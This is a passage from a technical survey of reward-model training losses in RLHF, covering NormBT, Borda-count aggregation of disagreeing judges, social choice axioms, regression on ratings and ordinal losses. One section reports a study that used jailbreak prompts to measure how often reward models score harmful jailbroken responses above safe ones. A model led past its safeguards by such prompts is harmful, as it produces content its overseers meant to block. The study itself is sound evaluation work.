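The first factor is the prediction error, which should determine the size of the update. The second is the distance between the two representations. Suppose the model gives equal scores to the two responses in each of two pairs, and the hidden states are 0.1 apart in the first pair and 10 apart in the second. The prediction error is 0.5 for both pairs, but the gradients have lengths 0.05 and 5. An update to $w$ from one pair changes that pair's own score difference in proportion to the square of the distance, so the second pair's score difference changes 10,000 times as much. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gradient that also grows with distance, assuming that the network is smooth.

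Their measurements agree. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, gradients were larger when the representations were further apart. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Many of these pairs are two almost identical programs, one of which has a decisive bug.

The proposed correction, NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by

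$$\frac{\mu}{\|h^c-h^r\|+\epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the distances and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training treats the weight as fixed when it computes the gradient. In the length example, weights of 1 and 1/5 move the minimum from $w = -0.21$ to about $0.46$, so the scorer misorders 30% of the pairs instead of 70%. For a fully flexible model under the Bradley-Terry assumption, fixed positive weights on the pairs would leave the minimum where it was. The correction therefore matters only because models and training are limited.

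Xie and colleagues trained two small language models as scorers on each of two sets of 80,000 comparisons:

| Base model and data | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, standard loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
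| Llama 3B, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | 80.3% | 81.5% |

With half the Unified-Feedback data and five random seeds, reasoning accuracy rose by 5.2 points (standard error 2.1) and the average by 1.5. Gains on three harder benchmarks ranged from 0.5 to 4.1 points. NormBT also selected better responses in best-of-N selection, as scored by a larger reward model treated as ground truth. Without the running average, the first model's average fell to 67.8%, well below its average with the standard loss. Putting margins based on human or model ratings inside the loss lowered the average for both base models, which is further evidence against margins as a general remedy. Xie and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning to train a policy on the corrected scores.

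NormBT and SA-DPO treat similar responses in opposite ways. NormBT gives close pairs more weight because they may contain subtle errors, while SA-DPO gives them a smaller margin because they may be interchangeable. Mohri and Zhong recommend edit distance for code so that small syntax errors are penalized less, although one wrong character can stop a program from running. Xie and colleagues had removed pairs with identical ratings from their data, so the remaining close pairs were more likely to contain real differences. They warn that NormBT could amplify noise in data with many near-duplicates. Developers could check whether their close pairs differ in ways that matter by collecting several judgments on a sample of them. If the judges mostly agree, the differences are probably worth learning, but if they split evenly, extra weight would mainly make the model fit noise.

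## What the loss preserves when judges disagree

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people, and the reward model has no information about who made which. If 60% of the recorded judgments favour one response, every judge may have been unsure, or 60% of the judges may always choose that response and the rest always the other. The logistic loss depends only on the pooled share, so it is the same in both cases.

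Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity or the instructions the judge was following. When a reward model gives each response a single score, the loss determines how that score combines the judgments from all these contexts.

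### The Borda count

Suppose judges compare every pair of responses to a prompt equally often, the number of judgments is unlimited, and the model can give each response any score. As before, $\mu(i,j)$ is the share of judgments that favour response $i$ over response $j$. Up to a constant factor, the pooled logistic loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{i\neq j}\mu(i,j)\log\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

Differentiating with respect to one score $r_i$ and setting the result to zero gives

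$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j) = \sum_{j\neq i}\mu(i,j).$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the response's win probabilities against all the others. Call it $B(i)$. The left-hand side is the same sum as the scores predict it. Adding the term for $j=i$, which is $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$, turns the condition into

$$G(r_i) = B(i)+\tfrac12, \qquad\text{where}\quad G(s)=\sum_j\sigma(s-r_j).$$

The function $G$ is the same for every response, and it increases with $s$. So $r_i > r_k$ exactly when $B(i) > B(k)$, which means the learned rewards rank responses by average win probability.

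This rule is called the Borda count in voting theory. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it, and the candidate with the highest average wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the result for a loss with a small added penalty on squared scores, which guarantees a finite minimum even when judges are unanimous. The proof doesn't assume a Bradley-Terry model. Under that assumption, the Borda order matches the order of true rewards, but a mixture of different Bradley-Terry judges generally isn't a Bradley-Terry model.

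### A majority winner in second place

Let 55% of judges rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and let the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats B with 55% of the votes and beats C with 55%, so it wins every majority comparison. B loses to A but beats C unanimously. The totals are

$$B(A) = 0.55+0.55 = 1.10,\qquad B(B) = 0.45+1 = 1.45,\qquad B(C) = 0.45+0 = 0.45.$$

The logistic loss therefore puts B first. Its minimum is at scores of about 0.99 for A, 1.52 for B and 0 for C. These scores reproduce each response's total but none of the individual comparisons:

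| Pair | Judges who prefer the first | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55% | 37% |
| A and C | 55% | 73% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

If the target loss is the share of judgments that the scores contradict, this is a failure of consistency. Even with unlimited data and an unlimited model, the learned order B, A, C contradicts 33% of the judgments, while the order A, B, C contradicts only 30%. Ranking B first is still defensible, since no judge ranks it last and 45% rank A last.

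The Borda count also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the judges who favour A claim to prefer C to B, the totals become 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, and A moves into first place.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the effects of hidden context in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Half of the labels record which response was more helpful and half which was less harmful, but the reward model's input doesn't include which criterion applied. They trained one model on each half and a third on both. They then took jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safeguards, and measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one.

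| Training labels | Jailbroken response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Adding the harmlessness labels to the helpfulness labels roughly halved how often the model preferred the jailbroken response, but it still did so far more often than the model trained on harmlessness labels alone. A jailbroken answer is usually more helpful than a refusal, so it can have a high average win probability. However, the experiment doesn't show that the Borda count caused this result, because any single score would have to compromise between the two instructions. The experiment also tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained on them.

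### Dependence on the sampled pairs

The derivation assumed that every pair is equally common. Suppose instead that the same judges, with the same opinions, compare A with B $w$ times as often as they compare each of the other pairs. The scores of A and B are equal at $w = 4.5$, and A scores highest when $w$ is larger. At $w = 10$, the scores are about 1.29 for A, 1.18 for B and 0 for C.

Developers often get their pairs by sampling two responses independently from a language model. The derivation still works in that case, with each opponent weighted by how often the model writes it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves this for DPO's implicit scores. In the A-B-C example, A comes first if C makes up less than 10% of the sampled responses, and B comes first if C makes up more. Two developers who hire the same judges can therefore learn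 opposite orders because one developer's language model writes C more often, and more data won't remove the difference. If developers choose pairs in some other way, the function $G$ can differ between responses, and the order need not follow any average win probability.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of judge, in which raising the frequency of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. To see how common such reversals might be, they estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, treating political groups as the types. Changing how often each option was sampled could alter the Borda order in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136. In half of the 306, moving 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough. These rewards come from a model of how people choose among survey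 answers, so the 20% isn't an estimate for chatbot responses, but it does suggest that reversals aren't limited to specially constructed cases.

In social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, this sensitivity violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) states that under this condition, the group's preferences about a third alternative must not affect the collective order of the other two. Here, adding C changes the loss's ranking from A above B to B above A.

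*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduced such a reversal with a trained policy. When the synthetic data contained two alternatives, RLHF gave almost all the probability to the majority winner. When the researchers added a third, RLHF gave almost all the probability to the other original alternative.

Maximal lotteries, the alternative method in that experiment, kept almost all the probability on the majority winner in both cases. A maximal lottery is a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. This method doesn't always satisfy IIA, and cyclic preferences are a counterexample. Suppose a third of judges rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. The maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. If C is removed, it gives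 A a probability of 1, so the odds between A and B change.

The logistic loss gives all three responses in this cycle the same score, since each has a total of 1. The scores therefore don't distinguish judges whose preferences form a cycle from judges who find the responses equally good. No simple repair exists, because Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more alternatives, any rule that always produces a transitive ranking, follows unanimous preferences and satisfies IIA must adopt the ranking of a single person. The Borda count's violation of IIA is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer another voting rule.

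IIA also refers to the assumption that, when one person chooses, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) objects to this assumption with the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". If a person is equally likely to choose "dog" or "cat", adding "feline" shouldn't make "dog" less likely, because "feline" means the same as "cat". But a model with one score per message lowers the probability of "dog" from 1/2 to 1/3. The usual reward model assumes IIA for an individual's choices, while the scores it learns from a mixed group violate IIA for the group.

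### Majorities, average welfare and proportionality

Whether the learned order is wrong depends on what the developers want from a mixed group. Under majority rule, A is the right answer in the example. Average welfare asks for the response with the highest average utility, and the rankings don't determine which one that is. Consider two populations that both produce exactly these rankings:

| | 55% of judges: utility of A, B, C | 45% of judges: utility of A, B, C | Average for A | Average for B |
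|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.945 |
| Second population | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

B is better on average in the first population and A in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method using only anonymous comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities, even from unlimited data. They also show that the learned order matches average utility if the hidden context only adds random noise to each response's utility, independently and with the same distribution for every response, and the noise meets a mild condition.

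They also show that a response's Borda count is an average over judges of percentiles, not utilities. Each judge's percentile is the rank of the response's utility to that judge among all the responses. If most responses have middling utilities, a very strong preference counts for little more than a fairly strong one.

In one hypothetical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on paying for college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The minority needs the information so badly that including it would raise average utility, but the loss favours leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to extreme preferences can be dangerous, because a small group may have extreme preferences for something harmful.

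Gölz and colleagues also compare RLHF and DPO with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which applies the idea behind maximal lotteries to language models. As before, distortion measures lost average utility, and $b$ is how consistently users choose the response with higher utility. With independently sampled responses and no KL constraint, RLHF's distortion is at least about $b$ and at most of order $b^2$, while NLHF's is about $b/2$, the lowest possible. When the policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, the same guarantee holds for NLHF, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in $b$. If the two responses in a pair are correlated, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for a given $b$.

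These are worst cases over populations, for a single prompt and a policy that can represent any distribution. They favour NLHF as protection against a bad population, but don't show that it gives higher average utility in an ordinary one. In the first population above, always choosing the majority winner A loses 42% of the available average utility, while the Borda count loses none.

Another possible objective is proportionality, which means that each group should get its favourite response some of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two responses that split the judges almost evenly. Without regularisation, RLHF and NLHF always give the slightly more popular response, so a tiny shift in opinion can completely reverse the policy. A proportional policy would give each response about half the time.

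With a KL penalty, the optimal policy spreads its probability across responses instead of always choosing the same one. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, it gives each response with a probability equal to its share of the votes. With more responses, the probabilities may not match the vote shares when judges' preferences differ. In the A-B-C example, 55% of judges put A first and none put C first, but the same settings give probabilities of 0.33 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.12 for C.

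Exact proportionality would give A a probability of 0.55 and B 0.45. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this from pairwise comparisons alone, because populations with different shares of first choices can produce the same win probabilities. They estimate which shares are compatible with the comparisons and construct a policy that gives each group's favourite a probability of at least some fraction of that group's share. Their method also has a setting that moves the policy toward a response that a majority prefers to each alternative, so developers can choose how to balance proportionality against majority preference.

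### Unanimous preferences and limited models

All these intentions seem compatible with requiring the learned scores to rank one response above another whenever every judge does. Social choice theorists call this requirement Pareto optimality. The Borda count satisfies it when scores are unrestricted, all pairs are equally common and each judge ranks responses consistently, because a response that everyone prefers to another beats any third response at least as often as the other does.

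*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) shows that the guarantee fails for linear reward models, which multiply each feature of a response by a weight and add up the results. The theorem covers the logistic, exponential and hinge losses and most other convex ones. The guarantee fails even when every judge ranks all the responses by their own linear rule.

A version with four responses shows the problem. Each response has two features, detail and accuracy:

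| Response | Detail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 2 | 1 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $y_3$ | 0 | 0 |
| $y_4$ | −0.001 | 0.0015 |

Two thirds of judges value detail and accuracy equally. The other third want as little detail as possible and ignore accuracy. Both groups prefer $y_4$ to $y_3$ because $y_4$ is slightly more accurate and slightly less detailed. When all pairs are equally common, the linear scorer with the lowest logistic loss has weights of about 0.35 for detail and 0.17 for accuracy, so it ranks $y_3$ above $y_4$.

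The judges disagree about the other five pairs, and those pairs largely determine the weights. The unanimous pair has almost no influence because its two responses are so similar, the same effect Xie and colleagues measured in neural reward models. The score difference between $y_3$ and $y_4$ is tiny, but the wrong weights also apply to responses outside the data. If one response has 2 units less detail than another but 3 units more accuracy, both groups would clearly prefer it, yet the scorer rates it about 0.19 lower.

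Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that more flexible reward models can still reverse unanimous preferences. Their proof covers polynomials of any fixed degree and networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2, given suitable limits on the parameters. They conjecture the same for transformers. The counterexamples grow with the model, and a polynomial of degree $d$ requires $d(d+1)+2$ carefully placed responses. A model flexible enough to score each of the compared responses freely doesn't reverse unanimous preferences among them, so the theorems don't establish how often large reward models do so.

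Better data can also help. Hollender and Kraiczy treat a comparison as an arrow in feature space from one response to the other. They prove that a linear model trained with a suitable convex loss follows every unanimous preference if the arrows point in all directions equally often and have the same length, provided that at least two judges differ. Evenly spread directions aren't enough on their own. Developers can make the lengths equal by rescaling the arrows, but spreading the directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones.

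Majority rule still fails under these ideal conditions, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable there. If a share $p$ of judges want the weights to point in one direction and the rest want another, majority rule requires the weights to switch suddenly at $p = 0.5$. Many developers would prefer the weights to move gradually from one direction to the other as $p$ changes.

### Training losses that follow majorities

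Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, reply that the failure of majority rule rarely matters in practice, because most datasets contain at most one judgment per pair. Each recorded win probability is then 0 or 1. If every pair has a judgment, a response's total $B(i)$ is the number of opponents it beat, and a response that beat all of them has the highest total. Xiao and colleagues prove that pooled training ranks such a response first and reproduces the majority order of the records when one exists.

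The guarantee concerns the recorded judgments, which may not match the majority of the population. Suppose a different randomly chosen judge labels each pair in the A-B-C example. A wins both of its comparisons, and so comes first, with probability $0.55^2 \approx 0.30$, while B does so with probability 0.45. In the remaining 25% of cases, the records form a cycle and the three scores are equal. A reward model that generalises across many similar prompts will also tend to average their labels, which brings back the pooled shares and the Borda count. The fact that pairs usually have a single label is therefore weak evidence that RLHF follows majorities.

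Xiao and colleagues propose a modified loss with a stronger guarantee. Developers collect several judgments on each pair, replace them with the majority's choice, and train on that label. The learned order then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of opponents they beat. In the A-B-C example, A beats two opponents, B beats one and C beats none, so the scores put them in that order. However, this method discards the size of the preference, because a 51% majority and a unanimous one produce the same label. If the majorities form no cycle, the logistic loss again has no finite minimum.

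Xiao and colleagues assume unrestricted scores. Ge and colleagues show that majority labels also help a linear model. If a linear scorer can represent the majority order, minimizing the modified loss recovers it. But no linear method that uses only the direction of each majority can also guarantee agreement with unanimous preferences. A linear model that can produce only some rankings may have to reverse a majority, and without the vote counts, the method can't distinguish a narrow majority from a unanimous one.

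Their own method satisfies both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some linear scorer could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most opponents. The method searches over rankings instead of minimizing a training loss, and it assumes that each judge's own ranking is linear.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. They add a separate correction to each response's linear score and look for the smallest corrections that satisfy the unanimous and majority preferences. If the majorities form cycles, the method discards enough of the non-unanimous ones to break them. The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so developers can apply only the linear part to new responses. A second version therefore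 adds a penalty for each comparison the linear part gets wrong. On a dataset of real preferences labelled by annotator, this version violated 16.12% fewer of these preferences than a linear model trained with the logistic loss.

### Training losses for average reward

Shirali and colleagues take the average reward across types of judge as the target. Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to a constant. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives an order that doesn't depend on those constants. This rules out, for example, maximising the reward of the worst-off type. Equal weights are the natural default, but Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of weights is social and political, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

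Anonymous comparisons can't identify this average, so the training data must contain something about the judges. Suppose there are $k$ equally common types, each following the Bradley-Terry model with its own rewards, and one judge of each type labels every pair. Let $\Delta_u$ be type $u$'s reward difference between two responses, and $\bar\Delta$ the average over types. Dividing the probability that all types choose the first response by the probability that all choose the second gives

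$$\frac{\prod_u\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = e^{k\bar\Delta}.$$

Preferences in the unanimous pairs therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model whose reward difference is $k$ times the average difference across types. Developers can discard every pair on which the types disagree and train on the rest with DPO's loss, multiplying the implicit score difference by $k$. With unlimited data, this recovers the optimal policy for average reward.

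The method can discard nearly all the data. If each of ten types finds the two responses equally good, all ten agree on only about 0.2% of pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that always recovers the optimal policy must discard the pairs with disagreement. The theorem applies to losses that train the policy directly and depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign.

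Shirali and colleagues tested the loss on Anthropic's comparisons, relabelled by three simulated types of judge that preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for a directly trained policy. The researchers redrew the three judgments on each pair until all three agreed, so they never had to discard a pair. Real judges don't give independent answers when asked the same question again, and the gain would probably be smaller if disagreement reduced the amount of data.

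A partial correction requires less information about the judges. DPO in effect replaces the average of $\sigma(\Delta_u)$ with $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$, and the error depends mainly on how much $\Delta_u$ varies between types. If the dataset records which pairs of judgments came from the same person, developers can estimate this variance and use it to adjust the predicted probabilities. The adjustment is approximate, but it moved the policy closer to the optimum in a small simulation.

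Separate reward models avoid the theorem's restriction. Developers who know each judge's type can fit one model per type, average the models' scores, and use the averages to label pairs for DPO or any other direct method. This uses all the judgments, including those on which the types disagree, but requires training and storing a model for every type.

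## Ratings and graded preferences

A bare comparison records which response a judge preferred, but not by how much. In some datasets, judges also rate every response, and in others they grade the strength of each preference, with labels such as "slightly better". The loss determines how much of this extra information the reward model's scores preserve.

### Regression on ratings and on differences

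Suppose judges rate $k$ responses to each of $n$ prompts, and let $s_{ij}$ be the rating of response $j$ to prompt $i$. Pointwise regression fits a scorer $r$ to each rating separately by minimising

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(r(x_i,y_{ij})-s_{ij}\big)^2.$$

Difference regression instead fits the gap between every two ratings for the same prompt:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}}\sum_{j<l}\Big(\big[r(x_i,y_{ij})-r(x_i,y_{il})\big]-\big[s_{ij}-s_{il}\big]\Big)^2.$$

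With unlimited data, pointwise regression minimises the mean squared error of the scores, and difference regression that of the reward differences.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask in *Pointwise or Pairwise* when pairwise comparisons lead to better decisions than pointwise ratings, because earlier experiments gave conflicting results. Pairwise comparisons improved mathematical reasoning in one study they cite and the ranking of speech quality in another, but neither method was consistently better in the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues.

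The main argument for differences is that ratings also reflect the prompt. Judges may give every answer to a hard question a low mark. One can write the expected rating as

$$r^*(x,y) = f^*(x,y) + b(x),$$

where $b(x)$ is the prompt effect, the same for every response to $x$. Take an easy prompt and a hard one with two responses each, and a scorer that knows only how detailed a response is. It can choose a weight $w$ for detail and one constant for all prompts.

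| Prompt | Response | Detail | Prompt effect | Rating | Score from pointwise regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 1 | 6 | 7 | 7.6 |
| Easy | B | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6.2 |
| Hard | C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Hard | D | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3.4 |

For each prompt, one more unit of detail raises the rating by 1. Pointwise regression nevertheless gives $w = -1.4$, because the hard prompt has the more detailed answers and the lower ratings. The resulting scores rank both pairs in the wrong order. Their mean squared error is 1.8, whereas the correct weight, $w = 1$, has an error of 9 even with the best constant. More data with the same pattern would give the same wrong weight.

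The prompt effects cancel in the differences. B's rating minus A's is $(2+6)-(1+6)=1$, and D's minus C's is $(4+0)-(3+0)=1$. Setting $w = 1$ fits both differences exactly.

A scorer that could recognise hard prompts would also avoid the mistake, by learning $b(x)$. Differencing makes this unnecessary, but it loses the overall level of the ratings. KL-regularised training doesn't need that level, although a developer does when filtering training data with one cut-off for all prompts. Differencing also removes only effects that add the same amount to every rating for a prompt. If a hard prompt halves the gaps between the ratings, differencing doesn't correct this.

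### The bounds for a finite class

Lee and colleagues assume that the class contains $f^*$ but not necessarily $b$ or $r^*$. They measure error after subtracting each prompt's average error, so a shared offset costs neither method anything. Let $S$ be the largest absolute score that any scorer in the class gives, $R$ the largest absolute rating, and $v$ the variance of the rating noise. For a class of $|\mathcal{H}|$ scorers, and leaving out constants, the squared error of pointwise regression is at most

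$$2\varepsilon_{\text{mis}} + \left(\frac{S^2+SR}{n}+\frac{v}{nk}\right)\log\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For difference regression the bound is

$$\left(\frac{S^2}{n}+\frac{v+SR}{nk}\right)\log\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

The misspecification error $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ is the lowest mean squared error, relative to $r^*$, that any scorer in the class can reach. It's 1.8 in the example with four ratings, and more data doesn't reduce it. It disappears from the bound for difference regression because the class contains a scorer $f^*$ for which $f^*(x,y)-f^*(x,y') = r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')$.

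The term $S^2/n$, which appears in both bounds, reflects variation between prompts. It shrinks only as the number of prompts grows, because more responses to the same prompts give little information about new ones. Rating noise averages out over all $nk$ ratings, which gives the term $v/(nk)$. The remaining term, $SR$, shrinks as the number of prompts grows under pointwise regression, but as the total number of ratings grows under difference regression. This distinction matters when prompt effects make the ratings vary much more than response quality does.

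With $S = 1$, $R = 10$, $v = 1$, 1,000 prompts and eight responses per prompt, the factor in front of the logarithm in the theorem is 0.064 for pointwise regression and 0.049 for difference regression. With 100 responses per prompt, the factors are 0.062 and 0.021. Apart from misspecification, the guaranteed gain from difference regression is therefore modest until each prompt has many rated responses.

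A worse upper bound doesn't prove that a method performs worse, so Lee and colleagues also construct a case where pointwise regression fails. In this case, pointwise regression selects a scorer that ranks the two available responses in the wrong order, and its regret stays proportional to $R$ however many prompts there are. With $n$ prompts, difference regression has zero regret with probability at least $1-(5/8)^n$, which exceeds 99.99% at 20 prompts.

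This advantage depends on the assumption that the misspecification is a prompt effect. Lee and colleagues prove that if it can vary between responses, no learning method can avoid a loss from it in the worst case. They leave open whether the assumption holds for language models and whether similar results hold for the logistic loss.

### Why neither method dominates

Linear scorers multiply $d$ features by weights. If there is no misspecification, the bounds for linear scorers, again without constants and logarithms, are

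$$\frac{vd}{nk}+\frac{R^2\alpha_0^2d}{(nk)^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{vd_C}{nk}+\frac{R^2\alpha_C^2d_C}{(nk)^2}$$

for pointwise and difference regression. Here $d_C \le d$ is the number of independent directions in which responses to the same prompt differ. The number $\alpha_0$ is large when a few responses carry most of the information about some weight, and $\alpha_C$ is the same for pairs of responses.

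Suppose the only feature is 2 for 1% of responses and 1 for the rest, and a true rating is the weight times the feature. Every rating then gives information about the weight, but 98% of pairs have identical features, so their rating differences contain only noise. Here $\alpha_0 \approx 2$ and $\alpha_C \approx 7$, and pointwise regression has the better bound. Now suppose one feature marks a rare kind of prompt, which makes up 1% of prompts, and another distinguishes the responses. Pointwise regression has to estimate the rare prompts' weight from very few examples, while difference regression cancels that feature. The values become $\alpha_0 \approx 7$ and $\alpha_C \approx 1.4$.

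Lee and colleagues also derive a sharper noise term for pointwise regression when the model is not misspecified, and it is no larger than the one for difference regression. Choosing between the two methods therefore trades bias against variance. Differencing removes the bias from prompt effects, but when those effects are small, it discards information that absolute ratings contain. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that comparisons across prompts helped when a simulated judge scored every response on a common scale.

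### Tests on simulated and language-model data

Lee and colleagues showed both sides of the trade-off in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt. Only one feature of a response affected its true value. For each prompt, the sampling policy favoured one value of this feature and produced the other with a small probability, so few pairs of responses were informative. Without prompt effects, pointwise regression had lower regret than difference regression in all eight problems at every nonzero probability they tried. When the probability was 2%, difference regression came to have the lower regret as they increased the prompt effects.

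For the language-model test, Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts from seven datasets covering chat, mathematics, code and summarisation, and had a three-billion-parameter model write 1,000 responses to each prompt. Three existing reward models rated the responses. They then fitted linear scorers to the responses' hidden states on 800 of the prompts, and measured the regret of picking the highest-scored response on the other 200.

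With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, difference regression had significantly lower regret under all three reward models. With 512 responses, regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower. Difference regression wasn't reliably better with fewer than 64. People rarely rate 64 responses to one prompt, although an automatic scorer easily can. Human ratings may have larger or smaller prompt effects than the scores of these reward models.

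### Fixed rules for graded comparisons

Graded comparisons compare two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt effect is less of a problem. The difficulty is turning verbal grades into numbers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common rules. As before, $\Delta$ is the score difference in favour of the response the judge preferred.

| Rule | Loss on one pair | Values, from the strongest grade to the weakest |
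|---|---|---|
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Weight | $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft target | $-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ | $p$ = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

Llama 2's developers tried the margins, and HelpSteer2's developers used the weights. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) calls its weights of 1, 3 and 10 margins, although they multiply the loss. The margin $m$ in the margin rule comes from the judge's label, unlike the margins that Mohri and Zhong introduced to restore consistency.

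A margin treats a grade as a minimum gap in reward, which can distort the scores badly when judges disagree. Suppose 60% of judges call A significantly better than B and 40% call B significantly better than A. Without a margin, the logistic loss is lowest at a score difference of 0.41. With a margin of 3 on every vote, it is lowest at 2.32, which under the Bradley-Terry model would mean that 91% of judges prefer A. Margins based on ratings also lowered average accuracy in experiments by Xie and colleagues.

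Weighting amounts to counting a strong preference as several weak ones. If every judge gives a pair the same grade, the weight doesn't change the best score difference. It only makes a model with limited capacity fit that pair more closely. If the grades differ, the weights can reverse which response scores higher. When 60% of judges find A slightly better (weight 1) and 40% find B significantly better (weight 3), A's weighted share is $0.6/(0.6+1.2) = 1/3$, and B gets the higher score. Some developers will want this, since it lets a minority with a strong preference outweigh an almost indifferent majority. But the weights are arbitrary, and choosing 1 and 10 instead would reduce A's share to 13%.

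With soft targets, each grade is a probability $p$. The best score difference is again the log-odds of $p$, so the four grades correspond to differences of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. These differences stay finite even when each pair has only one judgment.

### Ordinal likelihoods with learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues object that these rules don't derive from any model of how judges choose a grade, and that developers have to set the numbers by hand. They propose to learn the boundaries between grades, a standard method in statistics called ordinal regression. Order the grades from "much worse" to "much better", and place a threshold $\zeta_j$ between each grade and the next. The probability that a judge chooses a grade above threshold $j$ is

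$$\sigma(\Delta - \zeta_j),$$

where $\Delta$ is now the first response's score minus the second's. With a single threshold at zero, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The probability of a particular grade is the difference between two neighbouring values. For $\Delta = 2$ and thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, the probabilities are:

| Much worse | Slightly worse | About equal | Slightly better | Much better |
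|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.221 | 0.462 | 0.269 |

If the judge chose "slightly better", the loss is $-\log 0.462 = 0.77$. Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together. The model predicts a distribution over grades for a pair, but each response still has a single score. Afsharrad and colleagues also test an all-threshold loss, which adds a logistic penalty for each threshold, so the loss is larger when the prediction is more grades away from the judge's choice.

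With both losses, the scores and thresholds can grow without limit, as scores can with the ordinary logistic loss. If every pair falls within the right thresholds, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by 2 lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore penalise large thresholds, so the scale of the scores depends partly on the penalty.

The likelihood assumes that all judges share one set of thresholds for all prompts. But people use grades differently, which was a reason for collecting comparisons. Afsharrad and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed even when they perturbed every label by one grade, and they attribute this to the learned thresholds absorbing the bias. This result doesn't show what happens when each judge has different thresholds.

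They trained three language models of seven or eight billion parameters on each of two datasets with seven grades, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on two other benchmarks. Averaging over the six combinations gives:

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Best result, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 |
| Weight | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 |
| Soft target | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 |
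| Ordinal likelihood, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 |
| Ordinal likelihood, free thresholds | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 |
| All-threshold loss | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 |

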